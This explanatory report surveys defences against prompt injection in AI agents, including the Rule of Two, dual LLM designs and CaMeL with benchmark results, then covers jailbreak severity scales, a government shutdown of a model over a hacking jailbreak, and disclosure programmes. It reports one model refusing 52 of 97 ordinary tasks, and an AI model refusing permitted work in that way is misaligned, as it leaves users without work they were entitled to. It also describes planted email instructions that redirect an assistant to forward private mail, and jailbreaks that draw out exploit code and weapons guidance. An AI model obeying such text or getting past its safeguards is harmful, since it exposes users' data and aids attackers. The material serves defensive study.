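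Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker has planted instructions in that email to collect and forward private messages. An unrestricted assistant can read those instructions, open the inbox and send mail, so the attack can succeed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) would let an agent have at most two of three properties in one session:

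- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that lets an attacker steal data.

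Developers can remove any one of the three from the email assistant. If it reads only mail from trusted senders, the planted text never reaches the model, unless the attacker has taken over one of their accounts. If it has no access to private data, it has nothing to leak but is of little use with an inbox. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or sends mail only after the user approves the draft, it can read everything but can't forward the messages to the attacker. This last option probably keeps the assistant most useful.

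An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Memory complicates this because, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns, planted instructions can persist in an agent's memory and reappear later. A designer should therefore treat memories of untrusted text as untrusted too.

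Asking the user to approve actions works only if the user notices when something is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters, and that checking a draft is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen. The Frontier Model Forum adds that when people click through every request, their approval may provide only an illusion of oversight.

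### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The Rule of Two restricts the agent as a whole. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead divide the work so that some parts of the system can read untrusted text and other parts can act. They describe six designs, guided by the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
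|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content those actions use |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
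| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that can call tools and other models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

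With a fixed plan, the email assistant commits to reading the latest email and sending one reminder. The planted text can't add a search of the inbox, but it can change the reminder's recipient or wording.

In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model never sees the email. The reading model finds the address and stores it under a label, and the planning model tells the software to send the reminder to the address under that label. But the planted text can make the reading model store the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A misdirected reminder does little harm, but the user might have asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document.

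These designs suit some tasks better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning its actions in advance, because the content of an email should seldom determine them. An assistant that organises files may need to see the result of one command before choosing the next.

### How CaMeL handles the email

In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which closes the gap in the dual LLM design by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the same request about Bob:

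1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address it calls a second model, which has no tools and has to return something in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. Because the email is untrusted, so is the address.
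4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy. It sends the reminder if the recipient is someone the user already trusts, and otherwise asks the user.

If the planted text swaps in the attacker's address, the user sees a question about the unknown recipient. No step depends on a model recognising the attack, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker get past the interpreter.

Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. His main worry was that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may grow so tired of approval requests that they agree to everything.

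The interpreter can also miss a leak made up of several data transfers that are each permitted, as Xu and colleagues note. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including where the interpreter meets the ordinary software around it, and note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its security properties. In banking tests, planted instructions succeeded against it in two of 1,296 runs.

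### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They adapted AgentDojo, the test of simulated office and travel tasks, and ran 949 tasks under attack for each model and setting.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
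| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but these were fixed attacks, and a determined attacker would look for better ones. CaMeL would help a newer model by restricting what those better attacks could do, which this test can't measure. Fable 5's low rate may also be partly due to caution, since it refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking.

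The few attacks that got through CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent passed on text from an untrusted source as part of an instruction, and the next agent treated the whole instruction as trusted. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

In a separate test of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some loss is expected because the planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. Better models seem to handle this better, so the loss may keep shrinking.

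These figures don't reflect all of CaMeL's protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any security policies. The interpreter protected the plan but did not check where data went. In the email example, it would have stopped the planted text from adding a search of the inbox but would have let the reminder go to the attacker's address. Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in the banking tests.

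*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, also found that CaMeL left many ordinary tasks unfinished. On AgentDojo, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so the comparison is a rough guide.

CaMeL also uses more computation, particularly when an agent operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), it made models read about 64% more text and write 35 times as much. The planner has to write long programs to handle the many things that might appear on the screen.

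### Guidance and adoption in 2026

Official advice is more cautious than most of these designs. The six agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. This would likely rule out an assistant with access to someone's whole inbox.

AI companies have adopted some simpler limits. According to Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials, and some let users grant access to a tool or sensitive information for a single task. Developers have also built systems that stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in an address. Other developers steer users towards directories of vetted tools.

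The Forum doesn't say how many companies do these things, and it describes CaMeL without naming a product that uses it. So there is better evidence that companies restrict permissions than that they separate planning from reading. The Forum doubts that fixed restrictions alone can give the right balance of security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that detect attacks.

### When the answer itself is the harm

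None of these designs was meant to stop a malicious user from getting dangerous information. CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, as Xu and colleagues note. If the user asks for help with a nerve agent, the request comes from someone CaMeL treats as trusted and the answer goes back to the same person, so the interpreter would not block it. Meta likewise lists helping attackers among the threats the Rule of Two does not cover.

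Taking away all of a jailbroken model's tools wouldn't stop it from writing a harmful answer. Without network access, for example, the model can't carry out a hacking attack itself, but the user can copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere.

A business with a narrow purpose can avoid much of the problem by never showing users text the model has written. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, could match each question to an approved list and reply with a prepared answer or a link. It would fail on reasonable questions nobody had foreseen. A general assistant can't work this way, so its provider has to rely on refusals, filters and control over who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

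## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who acts on it?

The AI industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, though it produced two draft scales in the second half of 2026. Both give most weight to how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. The developer usually decides how serious a report is and how to respond. In June 2026 the US government intervened, deciding that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 threatened national security, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for more than two weeks.

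### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

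Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and those living in the United States. Many of Anthropic's own staff are foreign-born. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from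 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is consistent with the concern of one person familiar with the matter, who called the controls a "de-facto licensing regime" when they began. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

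### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic had already disclosed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in the model card, its safety report on the model, before the Amazon finding. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed that jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The two sides disagreed about how much the Amazon finding mattered.

Anthropic first called the technique a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Once the company had the report, it gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much weaker. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities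 that set Mythos apart, and had only given access to routine defensive work that Fable's filters block as a precaution.

The administration had said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

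The official's remark suggests that the two sides were measuring different things. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained and found that weaker models could produce it. The government seems to have looked at what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, in which case Haiku's ability to do the same task is not very reassuring. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report, but it doesn't show what the same technique might have produced for someone with harder targets and more time.

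Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and sided with Anthropic. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had received the kind of help that defenders need from AI. Her experience makes this the most useful outside opinion, although Anthropic gave her the report. CNAS took no side, and two weeks after the shutdown it still considered the severity contested, which it blamed on the lack of a standing process for assessing it.

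### Anthropic's draft scale

Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

*Capability gain* is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. The top score goes to output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets and types of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the top score, and a technique scores zero if finding it takes months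 of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding makes sense on a scale of this kind, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

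Simply adding the scores would overrate a useless jailbreak that is broad, easy and public, because it would score high on three axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

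Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero. The same discovery today would make the jailbreak CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would probably also have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0. Company officials had called the jailbreak relatively simple, which would otherwise count against Anthropic on the two axes for ease. Anthropic, whose model had just been suspended, therefore put its best argument first when it drafted the scale. But the principle isn't just self-serving, because CNAS, which proposed its own four axes four days before the controls ended, also rates a jailbreak as less severe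 when it unlocks only what people can already get.

CNAS would also score depth, which Anthropic's axes don't measure separately. Depth is whether a jailbreak keeps working for only one exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task by an agent. This could matter a lot for hacking, since a real break-in takes many steps.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a common Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only hacking. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so both companies at the centre of the June dispute are members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four factors, each scored from zero to three.

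| Factor | Score of zero | Score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
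| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The factors closely match Anthropic's, but the Forum groups them. Capability gain and scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, while the two kinds of ease measure how likely someone is to use it. The two results add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating, whereas Anthropic's draft uses it only to rule out jailbreaks that add nothing.

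Anthropic and the Forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares it with the output of the same model without safeguards. The Forum's comparison is easier to test because a developer can run the same tasks on both versions. But a complete jailbreak of a model only slightly better than free alternatives might then score three, even though the real advantage is small, unless assessors strictly apply the comparison with existing tools.

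The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also stresses that a company may still need to address a jailbreak rated zero under its ordinary policies.

Both scales measure how much a jailbreak adds to what is already available, so its severity rating falls as other models improve, even if nobody fixes it. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a high rating could go out of date quickly. Rating severity this way is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it tracks total danger poorly, because an ability can become more harmful as it spreads, while each new jailbreak that provides it scores zero.

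Neither scale has a factor for the number of companies affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring system from an organisation that runs a bounty programme, starts with this factor, which it calls the "blast radius". It treats a technique that works on ten models as fundamentally more dangerous than one that works on a single model. A shared industry scale seems the natural place to count affected companies, because no single developer can see how its rivals' models respond.

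The scales also rate a jailbreak without considering the application it is used in. Kumari reports that Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or an automated action. A jailbreak that adds nothing to a criminal's hacking skills could still do real damage through a company chatbot with access to customer records.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its full ability?

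Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named the ability that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it the jailbreak tax, in a 2025 paper, *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers about weapons are hard to check, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. The tax is the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

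They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found that accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Two disguises that beat Anthropic's older classifiers also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science, the first by 34% of its usual score and the second by 56%. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. Counting only the points above that, the score fell by about half with the first disguise and about 85% with the second.

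Other attacks barely reduce the model's capabilities, including harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4 and, apparently, the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The jailbreak tax, meaning this loss of capability, therefore appears to depend on the technique. One plausible reason is that some attacks make the model work to decode a disguised request or write in an unnatural form, while a fine-tuned model can answer plainly.

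An assessor who hasn't measured the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, would be safer assuming it is zero. A measured tax belongs under capability gain. Anthropic lowers that score when a technique produces many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones. Novices would gain most from a reliable answer but are the least able to tell which outputs work.

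### How researchers report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak often has no safe way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programmes for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher can't see.

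The agreements have no end date. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It's unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign, and some publish jailbreaks on social media instead, where criminals can copy them before anyone has fixed them.

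When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic launched a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. It is far more open than the biology programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but submissions aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the programmes better than the size of the risk does, because Anthropic badly needed to show a credible process after June. That is a guess about motives, but the order of events supports it.

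Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. The feedback forms have no field for explaining a method, and users get no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

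Companies may have reasons to stay silent about jailbreaks. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue for negligence. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own models also has a reason to understate their severity, because it likes to advertise how well those models withstand attack. Researchers face legal risk too, since trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the terms of use, and the usual protections for security research may not apply.

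### Who should decide?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Researchers should also be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers should publish their grading criteria and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. Reporting should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies should also regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes. The Forum's members have had an agreement to share such information since March 2025, but it is unclear whether Amazon used it before calling the White House.

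For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would receive reports, grade them on one scale, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline after which the researcher could publish. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988 and where no single software maker can suppress a report.

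The comparison with software has limits. A deadline helps only if the developer can fix the problem in time, and even a general description may help others find a close variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can often block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier, ready in under three weeks, supports this for one technique. But fixing one attack can leave others open, as the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 showed. A clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it a target for thieves.

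CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a simple patch, to limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. For a serious hacking jailbreak, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Testing the attack on other models early would have been especially useful in June, when Anthropic produced that comparison only after the shutdown.

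Anthropic has accepted part of this. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to let officials test the new safeguards independently, and to join a software vulnerability clearing house created by a presidential order of 2 June 2026. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using against power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

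In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. This was the first independent route for reporting such flaws, but it still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.
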